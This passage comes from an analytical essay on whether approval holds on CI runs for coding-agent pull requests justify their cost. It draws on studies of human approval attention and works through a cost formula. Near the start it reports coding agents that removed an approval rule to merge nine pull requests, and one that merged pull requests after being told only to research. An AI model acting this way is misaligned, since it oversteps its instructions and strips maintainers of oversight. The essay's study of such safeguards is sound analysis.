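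The agents' access also let them change the approval rule. On September 25, one session exempted administrators from it, and the agents merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule about two hours later. In August, an agent merged two pull requests although it had been told only to research and report.

Manji also surveyed the two engineers. One said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided. Both thought review was most useful when they tested the code against something outside the diff (the display of changed lines), such as real data. This is a problem for run approval because the approver is supposed to judge the code before it runs.

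The study covers merge approval at one small company, where its author managed both the agents and the engineers who answered the survey. But the same arrangement could defeat a hold, because an agent that has a person's token with enough permission can release ordinary held runs without a web login. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and reserving approval credentials for people.

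An agent approving held runs would also have less information than Manji's agent did. In the study, 57 of the 88 approval commands used a script that approved a pull request only if all its checks had passed, but a held run hasn't produced a result yet.

### Attention to permission prompts

Permission prompts resemble run approval more closely in one way, because the user must decide before anything runs. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

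Most commands are harmless, so approving 97% of them could be reasonable. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

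Anthropic used these results to justify turning on the automatic check by default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences than a maintainer would. Someone approving runs also sees fewer requests and can read the whole change. However, the planted commands were obvious, and a malicious test among hundreds of changed lines could be much harder to spot.

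In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who inspected diffs were more careful about some actions, including changes to CI and deployment settings. That is mildly encouraging for run approval, since GitHub asks the approver to inspect a diff. Developers who knew of any security incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review.

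*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust. Approvers may also be unable to tell from the prompt what will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever is in the script. Similarly, someone who hasn't read the tests and build scripts can't tell what an "Approve and run workflows" button will run.

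### Asking for a security check

An approver is also more likely to notice a security flaw when looking for one. In an experiment reported in *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), developers reviewed 160 lines of code with two security flaws. One wrote users' passwords to an error log, and the other protected passwords with an outdated method. Of the 33 reviewers who got no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of another 41 who were asked to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist made no significant further difference.

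The flaws in the experiment were ordinary mistakes, and someone trying to steal a key would probably hide the code better. Still, the experiment suggests that a team should ask approvers specifically whether the code could steal or damage something, rather than ask for a general review. Even then, around half of the reviewers missed each flaw.

None of these studies measured run approval itself, and nobody seems to have published one that did. A company could find out how often its own approvers notice an attack by adding a harmless imitation of a malicious test to some agent pull requests and counting how many people approve the runs.

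### A simple cost test

A project can still work out how attentive its approvers would need to be. A hold is worth its cost when

**p × d × L > c**

where:

- **p** is the chance that a push is harmful.
- **d** is the chance that the approver notices and refuses to run it.
- **L** is the loss if it runs.
- **c** is the cost of one approval.

Suppose a developer who costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each approval, so c is $15. Suppose also that the developer notices half of all harmful pushes and that a stolen publishing key would cost $200,000. The hold then pays for itself if more than about one push in 6,700 is harmful. If the project removes the key and could then lose at most $2,000, the threshold rises to about one in 67.

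The table shows how these thresholds change if approvers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers. All the dollar amounts are invented.

| Chance that the approver notices (d) | Threshold when L is $200,000 | Threshold when L is $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 67 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 18 |
| 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts | 1 in 670 | 1 in 7 |

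If one push in 2,000 were harmful, a hold protecting the $200,000 key would be worth having with the 50% approver but not with the 13.6% one. Nobody has a good estimate of what fraction of coding agents' pushes are harmful.

The cost and the chance of noticing also affect each other. A developer who glances at each change for one minute costs only $1.50 per approval but might notice just 5% of harmful pushes. The threshold is again about one in 6,700, the same as for the careful approver, but the two give very different protection. Suppose there are 10,000 pushes and two are harmful, so the project would expect to lose $400,000 without a hold:

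| Approver | Cost of approvals | Expected loss prevented | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful: 10 minutes, notices 50% | $150,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Hurried: 1 minute, notices 5% | $15,000 | $20,000 | $380,000 |

Both holds pass the test, but with the hurried approver the project is nearly as exposed as it would be without one.

### Which term each position disputes

Supporters of holding every run think that the loss L can be enormous and that the chance p of a harmful push is too high to ignore, because an agent may have read hostile text. If a stolen key would cost $2 million, the careful approver's hold would pay for itself if about one push in 67,000 were harmful.

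People who want runs to start at once mainly object that c is too low, because it covers ten minutes of reading but not the time Copilot or a reviewer may then spend waiting for test results. If each delay costs another $60, c becomes $75 and the threshold rises from one in 6,700 to about one in 1,300. They can also argue that d is low, since many reviewers don't want to read a change closely until its tests have passed.

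Removing what a run could steal reduces L, which helps even when d is zero.

Letting software choose which runs wait raises p among the held runs. With the earlier hypothetical detector, which wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, about one held run in 23 was harmful. At that rate, a $15 approval with a 50% chance of noticing the harm prevents an average loss of about $43, even when L is only $2,000. This calculation leaves out losses from harmful runs the software lets through, which a project would have to count separately.

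### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies only if GitHub holds the harmful run. If an attacker uses a trigger exempt from approval, as in several of the recorded thefts, the approver has no chance to refuse the run and d is effectively zero.

The test also compares the hold only with doing nothing. Moving a publishing key out of the CI test jobs might take a developer one afternoon, while approvals take someone's time on every push, so a hold can pass the test and still be a worse choice than moving the key.

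Some of the time spent on approval may be recovered later, because a developer who reads the change before the run may have less to read before merging. Early reading can also catch ordinary bugs. A hold might also lower p by discouraging some attackers, even if approvers rarely notice anything.

The people who spend time approving runs may not be the ones harmed by a bad run. If a stolen key lets someone publish malware, much of the harm falls on the people who install it. Maintainers who consider only their own losses will therefore hold too few runs.

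Finally, the formula treats each approval separately, although people may become less careful as requests pile up. If a company holds every agent run in 50 repositories, approving documentation changes could make its developers less attentive to a run that can reach the publishing key.
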